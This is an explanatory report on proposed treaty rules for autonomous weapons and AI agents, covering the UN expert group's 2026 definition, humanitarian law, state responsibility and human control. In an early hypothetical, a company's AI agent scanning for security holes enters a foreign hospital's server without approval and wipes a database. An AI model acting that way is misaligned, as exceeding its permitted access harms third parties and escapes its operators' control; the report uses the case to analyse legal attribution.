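# An International Treaty on Autonomous Weapons and AI Agents: Definition, Attribution, Due Diligence and Enforcement

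## What the treaty would regulate and the law that already applies

A treaty on autonomous weapons and AI agents would commit states to limits on weapons and software that act without a human decision at each step. States have not concluded one. Governments, the Red Cross, campaign groups and legal scholars have worked out the weapons part in some detail, and diplomats have discussed it at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014. The part on AI agents is newer and much less developed. Existing law covers much of what both kinds of system do, so the case for a treaty depends partly on what that law leaves out.

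An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select a target and apply force to it without further human intervention. Diplomats still argue over the exact wording because it determines which existing weapons are covered. Suppose a crew launches a small drone to circle for three hours above a road behind the front. The drone carries a camera and a stored profile of a tank, and it dives on the first object that matches. The crew chose the road, the hours and the profile, but nobody chose the specific target. The Turkish news outlet Anews points out in an explainer on the talks that the operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when, or where.

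An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, because a simple sensor and a fixed rule can select a target. A drone is also not an autonomous weapon just because it flies itself. RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, cites the American LUCAS drone, which US forces used against Iran in February 2026, as evidence that the problem already exists. The commentary describes a one-way drone that steers itself towards a target and explodes on impact. If a person chose the target beforehand, the drone only flew itself there, so it falls outside the definition.

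An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal through several steps and acts on other systems with limited human approval. Suppose a company asks an agent to look for security holes in its network. The agent lists the machines it can reach, reads their settings, writes a short program to test a weakness, and follows an open connection into a server that belongs to a hospital in another country. The test program wipes a database there. No employee knew about or approved the agent's access to the hospital's server.

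In both cases, what happened differed from what a person ordered, but the legal situations are less alike. The drone belongs to an army and operates in a war, where a detailed body of law governs every attack. The agent belongs to a business, spends nearly all its time on harmless work, and enters the hospital's server in peacetime, when the law of war does not apply. Diplomacy has also advanced further on weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes weapons negotiators going through a draft section by section in 2025. Many of the other conversations about AI and security that year were still about terminology and key concerns.

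### Treaty, protocol and non-binding text

A treaty binds the states that consent to it, normally by ratifying it. A state that has ratified a treaty breaks international law if it ignores a clause. The treaty itself imposes no duties on a state that has stayed out, although that state may have the same duties under another source of law.

A protocol is a treaty attached to a parent treaty, and it uses the parent's meetings and procedures. It is just as binding as any other treaty, and states consent to each protocol separately. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons of 1980, or CCW, contains mostly general provisions, and its protocols contain the restrictions on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state joining the convention must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. Before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, Human Rights Watch (2026), together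 with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for a new protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others.

Non-binding texts include declarations, guidelines, experts' reports and most resolutions of the UN General Assembly. States agree on the wording, but a state that later disregards it commits no legal breach. In October 2026, for example, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. The vote put pressure on the states that resist negotiations but did not legally oblige them to negotiate.

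The choice between these forms has divided the weapons talks for years. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a running history of the talks, lists four options that delegations had proposed by 2018: a binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, and no new measures. The mandate for the work from 2024 to 2026 called for elements of "an instrument" without prejudging what kind it would be.

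In a UN transcript of the session shortly before the adoption of those elements, Türkiye's delegate says that they create no new legal obligations. Several paragraphs contain the word "must", but on Türkiye's reading it only restates duties for states that already have them. So a state cannot breach a paragraph of the elements, even one worded like a treaty clause. It can only breach the older rule behind the paragraph, if there is one and it binds that state.

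### The convention and its expert group

The CCW has 128 parties, which meet regularly and hold a review conference every five years. They took up autonomous weapons in 2013, held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016, and created a standing Group of Governmental Experts, which has met since 2017. Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations, and states outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups can attend. Between 2024 and 2026 it met formally for 30 days under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who drafted a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks. The group and the conference above it decide by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. By September 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with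 Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), 70 of the parties wanted to start negotiating, a majority that could have been enough if decisions were made by majority vote.

As of December 2026, the parties have a non-binding text, the "set of elements of an instrument" that the expert group adopted on the night of 4 to 5 September. The group has a mandate to develop it further in 2027 and 2028. The parties have no treaty, and they have not decided whether the result will be binding.

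According to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch presented the 2026 elements to the parties a week later and summarised them. The elements characterise the weapons, affirm that the law of armed conflict applies to them, and call for control and human judgement over their use. They also contain measures on responsibility, accountability and reducing risk during a weapon's life. Bruun and colleagues report growing support for two-tier rules that would ban weapons nobody could use lawfully and limit all others.

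Human Rights Watch reports that, in the final session, states narrowed the elements from international law as a whole to the law of armed conflict alone. The elements therefore do not cover police use of an autonomous weapon at a demonstration, which would fall under human rights law.

### Three rules for every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every side in a war, whoever started it, and covers new weapons without needing an update. The expert group accepted in 2017 that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons. The fullest statement of the rules on attack is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Some states, including the United States and Türkiye, have not joined the protocol, but most lawyers hold that its core rules also bind them as customary law, which arises when states generally follow a practice and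 accept it as law.

**Distinction** obliges attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to aim only at the military ones. A drone may lawfully hit a tank on the road but not the tractor behind it. This is harder when a target's status changes over time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and watches over IHL, gives the example of a civilian bus that an army uses to move troops in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but not if it has gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. People can change status even faster. A soldier who surrenders, or who lies wounded and no longer fights, is protected from attack, and a sensor looking for uniforms and rifles could easily miss the change.

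**Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. For example, destroying one supply truck does not justify killing the crowd in the market beside it. The rule has no formula for weighing military advantage against civilian lives, so somebody has to make a judgement. Lawyers ask what the commander could reasonably have expected before the attack, so the number of deaths alone does not settle whether it was proportionate.

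**Precautions** are the feasible steps that attackers must take to spare civilians. Attackers must check the target, choose a weapon and a time that reduce the danger, and call off the attack if the target proves to be civilian. For example, they should wait until a market closes before attacking if they can.

All three rules presuppose that somebody makes these assessments. A pilot who fires at a vehicle on a screen makes them about that vehicle at that moment. The crew of the circling drone has to make them at launch, without knowing where or when the drone will strike, and the road will look different in two hours. The attack can be called off only if the crew is still watching and can still communicate with the drone, or if the drone can detect that something has changed.

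Russia's delegate told the September meeting that existing law applies in full and that there is no convincing argument for further restrictions. Existing law does already make a launch unlawful if the crew cannot form a reasonable expectation about civilian harm. But Russia's argument works only if states agree on what the existing rules require of a crew in that position, and they do not. According to Bruun and colleagues, states even disagree about whether IHL already requires human control. The general rules also set no maximum flight time or area and do not list permitted targets. Austria's delegate warned that each government would then fill the gaps in its own way.

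The ICRC goes further and asks for two rules that would add to IHL. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The other would allow autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, which, unlike a bus, do not switch between civilian and military use. Neither rule is in the 2026 elements, and the ICRC considered their absence from the July draft a serious weakness.

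By contrast, IHL applies to an AI agent only if someone uses it in connection with an armed conflict. The hospital example falls under general international law, specifically the rules on respecting other states' sovereignty and preventing harm across borders. None of these rules is as specific as the rule of distinction, and governments disagree about how they apply to computer networks.

### Responsibility, guilt and compensation

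According to the chair's summary of the expert group's 2020 session, reproduced by Digital Watch, IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines. Under all of this law, the question when something goes wrong is which state or person is responsible.

For states, the answer comes from rules that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out in 2001. A state commits an internationally wrongful act when two conditions are met together:

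1. The conduct, which may be an action or a failure to act, is attributable to the state.
2. The conduct breaches an international obligation that binds the state at that time.

The commission's articles never became a treaty, but international courts cite many of them as statements of customary law. The expert group confirmed in its 2022 report that a state is responsible for each of its internationally wrongful acts involving autonomous weapons.

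If the drone hits the bus after the bus has gone back to civilian use, the strike is easy to attribute to the state, because soldiers are organs of the state and their acts count as its own. Breach is harder to prove. A civilian death is not enough, and an investigator would have to show that the crew launched without adequate checks, or over too wide an area, or for too long. In the hospital database case, the obstacle is attribution. A private company's conduct is not normally attributed to its state, so a claim against that state fails, even if the same intrusion by the state's intelligence service would have been plainly unlawful. The hospital's government could still argue that the other state breached a duty of its own by failing to prevent the harm.

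A new treaty would mostly affect the second condition, breach, by making states' obligations more precise. Compliance with a limit on flight time is far easier to test than compliance with a duty to take feasible precautions. For AI agents, attribution is the harder condition to meet, so more precise obligations would help only if they fell on the state itself, such as a duty to supervise companies on its territory.

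A state responsible for a wrongful act must stop it if it is continuing and make full reparation, by restoring what it can, paying for what it cannot, or formally acknowledging the wrong. Criminal guilt belongs to individuals, and a court generally has to find a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful result. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. If one officer approved an outdated target profile, another cut short the tests, and the crew trusted both of them, the state may well be responsible for the strike on the bus although no one involved is a war criminal. Convicting an individual does not release the state from its own obligations.

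A duty to compensate can also exist where nobody has broken any rule. Lawyers often call this liability, to distinguish it from responsibility for a wrong. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, the standard example, a state that lawfully launches a satellite must pay if the satellite falls on someone's house, and the victim's government need not prove a mistake. No treaty contains a similar rule for autonomous weapons or AI agents, though one would spare victims from having to find the error inside a complicated system.

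### The parts of a treaty

A treaty on these systems would first need a definition, because its duties would attach only to what the definition covers. It would then require human control of the weapons covered and decide how to treat targeting tools, which propose targets for a person to formally approve. AI agents need their own threshold, since almost all software acts without approval at some step. Rules on attribution would connect a machine's act to a state. Where they fail to, a duty of due diligence can still require that state to take reasonable steps against harm by others. The treaty would also need to address compensation for victims and punishment for individuals. Both depend on evidence, as does checking whether parties keep their promises. Finally, enforcement rules would set out what the other parties can do once they know that one of them has broken the treaty.

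## Defining an autonomous weapon

The expert group's texts contain a "characterization" of lethal autonomous weapon systems rather than a "definition", a looser term that allowed delegations to agree on a working description and keep the right to change it. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 31 August, Pakistan's delegate explains that the characterization identifies the systems under discussion but does not prohibit or permit anything. The bans and limits are in later paragraphs. A weapon that fits the description might therefore be subject only to a duty to test it and keep it under human control, while a weapon that does not fit is not subject even to that duty.

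It is fairly settled that an autonomous weapon is one that selects and engages targets without human input. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of targeting, calls this the predominant view, and the Pentagon's and the ICRC's definitions are variants of it. The delegations in Geneva mostly argued about how much a person can decide before launch if the weapon is still to count as autonomous, and about whether it has to be lethal.

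### Three verbs and an "and"

*Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the expert group's draft of 18 December 2025, covered any "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that could "identify, select, and engage a target" and do so "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks".

The opening words deal with weapons whose parts are spread across several devices. One drone may carry the explosive and another the camera, while a computer in a truck runs the recognition software. If the definition covered only single devices, a government could divide the work among three machines and argue that none of them was an autonomous weapon. Russia's delegate wanted to be sure that such distributed systems counted. Israel's delegate worried that, because weapons draw on a great deal of outside information, "functionally integrated"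 might also cover equipment that merely supplies it. The American delegate suggested referring to components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to carry out the three tasks, which South Korea and others could accept.

Identifying a target means recognising that something on a sensor is of a certain kind, such as a tank. Selecting it means choosing that tank to attack, and engaging it means using force. Because "and" joins the verbs, a weapon must do all of this alone to count as autonomous, and each verb added this way narrows the definition. A drone whose software recognises tanks and outlines them on a pilot's screen falls outside the definition if the pilot picks which one to attack, because the drone does not select. A heat-seeking missile that steers itself towards a jet and explodes also falls outside if the pilot locked it on to that jet, because the pilot did the identifying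 and selecting. If "or" replaced "and", both would count as autonomous weapons, along with most of the guided weapons in service.

The last phrase is about timing. The crew of the circling drone decided a good deal before launch, but nobody took part while the drone looked for a tank. The December draft stated separately that a system is not excluded from the characterization just because a human operator sets the parameters of the target. The possibility of human intervention does not exclude a system either. A sailor who watches an automatic gun with a finger near the stop button has not intervened until he or she presses it.

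The word "identify" caused the most disagreement in 2025. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the group dropped the word in May 2025 and restored it in December. Norway's delegate later called the change a big concession, because identification had earlier been an alternative to the other functions and now a weapon had to perform it as well to meet the definition.

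The concession matters when people recognise the targets and a machine chooses among them. Suppose scouts have established that twelve vehicles in a wood are tanks, and a weapon flies there and picks which one to hit. The weapon selects and engages a target, but whether it also identifies one is debatable, and a government that wanted the weapon left unregulated would argue that it does not. A bolder government could claim that the engineers' work in building the tank profile also counts as human identification.

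Sari thinks that including "identify" in the definition rests on a mistake about how armies choose targets. In NATO's targeting cycle, political guidance first settles which sets of targets may be attacked. Staff then locate possible targets, check the intelligence on them, decide whether they are lawful objectives and rank them. Immediately before firing, somebody confirms that the object in view is the right one. People always do some of the identification before launch, when they choose the target profile and set how closely an object must match it. So no weapon, however autonomous, does all of its own identifying or selecting, and a strict reading of the three verbs would cover very few weapons. Sari recommended returning to "select and engage" and treating identification as part of selection.

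InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the September agreement, gives the adopted description as one or more weapons that can work together to identify, select and strike a target with force, without human intervention, so the group kept all three verbs.

### What paragraph 25 lets in and leaves out

The characterization is in paragraph 25 of the 2026 elements. Its first subparagraph, 25A, has an inclusion sentence and an exclusion sentence. In the version under discussion on 31 August, the inclusion sentence kept a system within the description even if a human being "designs, programs or otherwise determines a set of potential targets" or their characteristics. The exclusion sentence took a system out if "the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" determined "the specific target or specific group of targets".

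The description covers the circling drone, because its crew supplied only a target profile, but not a missile that its operator has aimed at one particular tank. The December draft had no exclusion sentence, and Norway's delegate called its addition to the June text a marked step back. Brazil's delegate explained that many states wanted to be sure the description did not cover fire-and-forget weapons, which need no guidance after launch and which armed forces have had for decades. The heat-seeking AIM-9 missile, for example, was first used in combat in 1958 (CNAS, 2021).

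There is a good legal reason to draw the line at the specific target. As Sari points out, attackers have to verify the particular object they are about to hit. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets is not enough, because the object on the sensor may be a civilian van. An officer who has chosen a specific launcher can complete this check before firing, but if the weapon selects the target, the check has to wait until the weapon has detected something.

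But the argument is weaker if the officer's information is out of date when the weapon strikes. Brazil's delegate raised the case of a munition sent against one specific target that searches for it over hours or days. By the time it strikes, the surroundings may have changed so much that it poses the same problem as a weapon that selects its own target. Brazil proposed that the exclusion should apply only if the personnel had also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland, Switzerland, Panama and New Zealand liked the idea, and Germany wanted to study it. Norway thought that even weapons with individually chosen targets belonged in the description if they could operate for a very long time or over a wide area.

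Groups of targets caused a second difficulty, which Pakistan's delegate stated most clearly. In practice, soldiers identify groups by their characteristics. If "all tanks in this valley" is a specific group of targets, then the exclusion sentence cancels the inclusion sentence, and a munition released over a wide area to search for anything tank-shaped no longer counts as an autonomous weapon. Such munitions were the reason for the talks. The ICRC wanted to change "specific group of targets" to "group of specific targets". Bangladesh's delegate explained that under the ICRC's wording a person has determined each member of the group, while under the chair's wording a person may have determined only the group.

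The placement of "specific" affects which weapons the description covers. CNAS describes an old American design for a long-range missile, ATACMS, that was to carry six anti-armour submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a concentration of vehicles. A human operator selects the concentration, but each submunition then searches for an armoured vehicle and attacks it without anyone having decided which one. The missile is outside the description if the wording is "specific group of targets", because the operator chose the group, but probably inside it if the wording is "group of specific targets".

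The chair, In den Bosch, kept the paragraph out of the line-by-line reading on 3 September, saying in the United Nations transcript of that day that it might still change. On 4 September, a few hours before the adoption, the chair read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded, and the United Nations transcript of that session records them:

- The words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. What a system can do decides the matter, and the purpose of its design and its primary function do not. The group had considered proposals along those lines and had not adopted them.
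- A "specific group of targets" is a grouping that the personnel behind the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified.
- A category or class of targets, within which the system works out what to attack, is something else. A weapon with that kind of instruction stays inside the characterization.

The last two points address the issue Pakistan raised. "All tanks in this valley" is a class, so a munition that searches for targets in that class is an autonomous weapon. The column targeted by the ATACMS missile is a formation, so that missile falls outside the definition. The chair's statement did not address Brazil's question of how old the human decision may be.

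Nobody contested the understandings when the chair invited comment, which gives them some weight, but they are still one official's oral interpretation of a non-binding text. Türkiye's delegate said on the record minutes later that paragraph 25 was merely descriptive and would not prejudice later understandings, and subparagraph 25C expressly leaves the characterization open to change. After the adoption, Stop Killer Robots complained that states had diluted the text in the final hours, and *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, mentions the definition as one of the parts that appeared to have been weakened. The chair's reading is more favorable to the campaigners than those accounts suggest, but treaty negotiators have no duty to follow it.

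### Lethality and the maker's intentions

The group's mandate covers "lethal" weapons, and for years delegations disagreed about what the word adds. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a campaigners' newsletter on the September 2025 session, quotes the chair's attempt to settle the question: "Lethal refers to the capacity to cause death to a person." That sentence was gone from the text within the week, but the text still clarified that a system is not excluded from the description just because it can be used to injure people or destroy objects without killing anyone.

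Several military powers also wanted the definition to require lethality. Russia asked for a description limited to attacks "causing death to a person", since otherwise it would also cover strikes that only damaged infrastructure. The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force". Norway replied to Russia that nobody could then tell whether a weapon was a lethal autonomous weapon until after it had gone off. A loitering munition would be one if it killed a driver but not if it hit an empty truck. Norway considered lethality at most a capacity of a weapon. Austria and Panama added that IHL has no category of "lethal" weapons, because it also protects people from injury and civilian objects from damage.

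The American position in Geneva is narrower than American practice at home. The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which Scharre (2023) reproduces with a commentary, applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. The two may be less inconsistent than they look, because a military risks little by supervising its own weapons broadly but more by accepting a broad international text that other governments can invoke against it.

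In a related proposal, Israel wanted to replace "can" with "is designed to", arguing that design reflects a weapon's purpose and that the CCW's existing protocols use those terms. India leaned toward the same change but did not insist on it. China wanted the text to specify that these weapons are designed to kill people and capable of doing so.

The convention has some experience with such wording. Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons, which it defines as those "primarily designed" to set fire to things or burn people. White phosphorus shells cause severe burns, but governments can say that their primary purpose is to make smoke, which puts them outside the definition. India's delegate, though sympathetic to "designed to", acknowledged that "primarily" had led to disputes. Switzerland objected that a design test would shift attention from what a system can do to what its makers say it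 is for. Norway called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove" and pointed out that few weapons are designed specifically to kill human beings. Most are designed to blow something up, and an anti-tank drone would fall outside China's version even though the tank has a crew.

The capability reading therefore prevailed, at least on the record. The phrase "with the use of force", as InfoCom renders it, appears to be the compromise on lethality, because it mentions force in the opening sentence without requiring a death.

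### How the ICRC and three governments define the weapon

The ICRC has the shortest definition and one of the widest. According to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026), it covers any weapon that selects targets and applies force to them by itself. It doesn't include the words "identify" or "lethal", and it has no exclusion sentence. The ICRC still called the July draft of paragraph 25 workable and urged states not to narrow it, which suggests that it cares more about the prohibitions that depend on the description than about perfect wording.

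The American definition has shaped the debate since 2012. Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot?* quotes the Pentagon's directive of that year, which defines a weapon as autonomous if it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The 2023 version, Directive 3000.09, drops the word "human", but *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) notes that the directive defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same. In June 2026 the Pentagon was ordered to revise the directive, which may change these terms.

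The directive also defines a second class, semi-autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), these "only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected, and they include fire-and-forget missiles. The exclusion in paragraph 25 describes almost the same class, so the expert group in effect excluded the American category of semi-autonomous weapons from its work.

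American officials also insist on looking at how soldiers use a weapon. A statement by the U.S. government (2020) describes a missile that can recognise and attack tanks on its own. The missile is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies one tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends the same missile, running the same software, to loiter over an area and find a tank. For the same reason, the U.S. government's *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017) rejects any test based on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is. The relevant test is whether people rely on the weapon to choose its target.

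China proposed a much narrower definition in a working paper it gave the expert group in April 2018. The paper listed five features: the weapon is lethal, it operates without human control through the whole task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of circumstances and targets, and it learns and expands its abilities beyond what people expected. If a weapon must have all five, the definition covers almost nothing that an army would want to buy, and a ban would require signatories to give up little or nothing. Any weapon with an off switch would fall outside the definition, and a weapon that kills regardless of its target is already unlawful because IHL prohibits indiscriminate attacks.

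In August 2026, China's delegate still wanted a narrow scope but proposed a different way to achieve it. The delegate said the group should leave aside weapons that have existed for a long time and those that other rules already govern, and should delete the inclusion sentence, which China considered vague enough to cover ordinary missiles. The chair answered that removing either half of 25A would tear the text apart.

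France divides these weapons by how much of the task the machine performs. Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, an AFP report from November 2026, describes a French policy that bans lethal autonomous weapons and permits "partially autonomous" ones, over which a commander exercises "appropriate control". How much control is appropriate varies with the system and the operation. The policy uses the term "lethal autonomous weapon" more narrowly than the UN text does. France's delegate supported paragraph 25 as a broad and technologically neutral description, and a weapon that a French commander sends to choose its own targets within strict limits could well fall inside it. France would then be using, lawfully in its own view, something that the UN text calls a lethal autonomous weapon. This would not contradict its support for paragraph 25, which does not ban the weapons it describes.

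### Five weapons, three tests

The arguments involve three tests for whether a weapon is autonomous. A capability test is based on what the machine can do unaided. A design-purpose test is based on what its makers intended, and China's version, given below, requires that they built it to kill people. A mode-of-use test is based on who chose the target in a particular attack.

| Weapon | Capability: can it find, choose and hit a target unaided? | Design purpose: did its makers build it to kill people? | Mode of use: did the machine choose the target? |
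|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel landmine | Yes, if a footstep counts as identifying a target | Yes, to kill or maim them | Yes |
| Ship's close-in defence gun, switched to automatic | Yes | No, to shoot down missiles | Yes |
| Missile with target recognition, locked on to one tank by its operator | Yes | No, to destroy tanks | No |
| Loitering munition sent to hunt radars in an area | Yes | No, to destroy radars | Yes |
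| Drone that struck a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 | Yes, if the findings from the wreckage hold | Unknown | Yes if the target was the tanks, no if it was the gas station |

**The landmine** is the oldest weapon in the table and the hardest to classify. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a researcher at the French institute IFRI, told AFP that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. Nobody chooses the victim, but a pressure plate cannot tell a soldier from a child or a cow, so it is a stretch to say that the mine identifies anything. South Africa proposed in August to require that a system can "positively identify" its target, which would exclude mines. Norway's delegate pointed out that this would also exclude every other weapon too crude to recognise what it hits, and those are the most worrying ones. Whether the definition covers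 mines matters little, since other treaties already restrict or ban them and the Pentagon's directive does not apply to them.

**The close-in gun** protects a ship from missiles that arrive within seconds. Radar finds the missile, a computer identifies it as a threat, and the gun fires before a sailor could react. The best-known example is the American Phalanx. E-International Relations' *Effective, Deployable, Accountable* (2021) reports that such defences have existed for at least forty years. It calls them relatively uncontroversial because they operate within strict parameters that they cannot change, and because shooting down a missile raises few legal or ethical problems. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can operate automatically under human supervision.

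Under a pure capability test, all those countries own lethal autonomous weapons, and the same is true on a plain reading of paragraph 25. When the crew switch the gun to automatic, they have determined a class of targets, incoming missiles, and the gun selects among them. Norway's delegate thought this was harmless because the gun raises no particular concern about human control and could satisfy any resulting duties. Other governments don't want to have to show this for equipment on every warship they own. Subparagraph 25C allows negotiators to exempt certain types of system later, and the gun is the obvious candidate.

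The missile is the only weapon in the table that is autonomous by capability but clearly not by use. Under the chair's understandings, capability decides, but the exclusion sentence depends on what the personnel did, so paragraph 25 contains both tests. The most sensible way to reconcile them is to apply them at different times. When an army buys and tests the missile, the missile falls within the description because it can find its own targets. When a gunner fires it, an attack locked on to one tank falls outside the description, but an attack that sends it to search a valley falls inside. The text does not spell this out, and a government could instead argue that a missile it only ever fires at chosen targets never falls within the description. Outsiders would find it hard to check that the missile is only used this way, since the two kinds of launch may look identical from the ground.

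The Israeli Harpy is the clearest case of a weapon that selects its own targets. Sari describes how a crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. The Harpy circles, detects radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of enemy air-defence systems, and dives when it finds a match. If the radar stops emitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. People decide in advance that enemy radars are lawful targets, compile the library and set the confidence that a match requires, but the weapon finds and attacks the particular radar.

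Only the design test excludes the Harpy, and China's version does so because its makers built it to destroy equipment. Israel's proposed version requires only that a weapon be designed to identify, select and engage targets with lethal force. The Harpy is clearly designed to identify, select and engage targets, so its status depends on whether attacking a radar, which tends to have a crew, counts as using lethal force. The ICRC's proposed limits would restrict the Harpy least, since a military radar is military by nature. A state could accept that the Harpy is an autonomous weapon and go on using it.

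The Zaporizhzhia drone is hard to classify. According to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India, human operators directed it towards a gas station, and its software then selected the specific object to hit. The Russian strike killed three civilians, though the Ukrainian state news agency had at first reported two dead and nine injured. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer powerful enough to run image-recognition software on board, and software that appeared to use visual recognition to pick the target. They believed the target was a set of propane tanks.

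The computer alone would prove little, since drones also carry such hardware for navigation. The recognition software is stronger evidence, though the finding comes from one side of the war and rests on an examination of debris. If the findings are right, the drone passes the capability test. How paragraph 25 applies to it still depends on what "the target" was, a term the chair's understandings do not define. Russia could say that its operators determined a specific target, the gas station, and that the software only chose the best point to hit, as many guided missiles do. Or it could call the tanks and pumps a specific group that its personnel had determined. Ukraine could answer that the operators supplied a place, which is not a target, and that the software found the tanks and attacked them.

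On the reported facts, Ukraine's reading is the better one, because the description is about who picked the object that the weapon struck. There would be no dispute if the operators had simply given the drone a larger area to search, since the drone would then clearly have picked the target, or if they had marked the tanks on a screen, since the choice would then clearly have been theirs. The classification depends on a few seconds of the flight, and the evidence available to outsiders for those seconds is a damaged computer.

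The strike's lawfulness does not depend on how paragraph 25 classifies the drone, because the rule of distinction protected the people at the gas station either way. The classification would decide whether Russia also owed any further duties a treaty attached to autonomous weapons, which is why governments have argued over single words. In August, Norway advised erring on the side of a broad description, because negotiators can add exceptions as the rules take shape, whereas a narrow description is hard to widen once agreed.

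## Human control and targeting tools

The drafts behind the 2026 elements took the two-tier approach to what an army may do with a weapon that fits the description in paragraph 25. The limits in the second tier mainly require human judgement and control. The December 2025 draft is the best guide to how the tiers work, because it still contained provisions that states removed in September 2026.

### What the text forbids

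The GGE on LAWS's December draft prohibited autonomous weapons that by nature cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot be used in compliance with IHL. International law already prohibited all of these, so a state that accepted the list gave up no weapon it could lawfully have. The list also covers few weapons, because a state could use almost any autonomous weapon lawfully somewhere, if only against warships in an empty stretch of sea.

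A further ban depends on the attack as well as the weapon. It forbids the use of an autonomous weapon if its "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The crew of the circling drone must therefore be able to predict what it will do over that road, including when a tractor comes into view, and to confine the harm. Suppose trials have shown that the drone mistakes one tractor in five for a tank. The crew can anticipate its effects quite well but cannot limit them on a road that farmers use, so they may not launch it there, though they may still launch it over a road that civilians have abandoned.

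A paragraph in the December draft also directed states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for the few they need for training and for developing countermeasures. The chair removed it on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal. The remaining bans are about use, so they do not stop a government from building or exporting a weapon that it is not allowed to use.

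### What control consists of

For the weapons that an army may use, the December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures to achieve it. For the circling drone, they would work roughly as follows:

- An officer in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations, looking especially at how the drone identifies, selects and engages targets.
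- The crew limit the types of target (tanks), the duration (three hours), the area (one stretch of road) and the number of engagements the drone may carry out alone.
- The drone cannot significantly change its own mission. If it finds no tanks, its software may not add trucks to the list, even if it learns during the flight.
- The crew can deactivate the drone in time, or the drone destroys or disables itself.

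The limits on time and area keep the crew's assessment at launch from going out of date. The limit on the number of engagements matters little for a drone with one explosive charge, but a great deal for a machine that carries twenty munitions. Norway's delegate described it as a practical way to make the machine return for fresh authorisation. The chair had dropped this limit from the text under negotiation at the start of September, reasoning that "scale of operation" already covered it. Nigeria, Portugal, Egypt and the ICRC wanted it restored, while Denmark welcomed its removal.

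None of the measures contains a number. In the United Nations transcript of that debate, the ICRC's delegate says they set no maximum area or duration and reflect what armies already do with existing weapons. A state could therefore call three weeks a limit on duration. Belgium found a gap in the rule on changing the mission, since the chair's version let any human authorise a change. Under that version, an employee of the weapon's manufacturer, in an office far from the war, could approve a new target list proposed by the weapon. Belgium wanted the text to specify a human who is operating the system.

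### The case for asking less

Governments that wanted weaker wording had a legal argument and a practical one about speed. Singapore's delegate pointed to air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds and no operator could intervene meaningfully. Finland's delegate added that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack, and that an autonomous weapon's own software may be able to call it off later than a distant operator could.

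Hardly anyone was demanding constant supervision, though these are good reasons not to require it. The ICRC, Switzerland, Ireland and France accepted that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, which does not necessarily mean steering the weapon. Norway's proposal stated that constant direct control was unnecessary. It called for people to be able to act on their judgement if the law requires them to reassess, as the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I sometimes does.

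Australia, Canada and Israel made the legal argument that human control is a way of complying with IHL, not a separate rule. Israel's delegate wanted the control measures presented as examples that a state may use where appropriate. China objected that limits on scale, duration and area were too restrictive. According to the UN transcript, Russia's delegate told the later preparatory meeting that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. Responding to the general point, Pakistan's delegate warned against turning safeguards into a menu for states to choose from.

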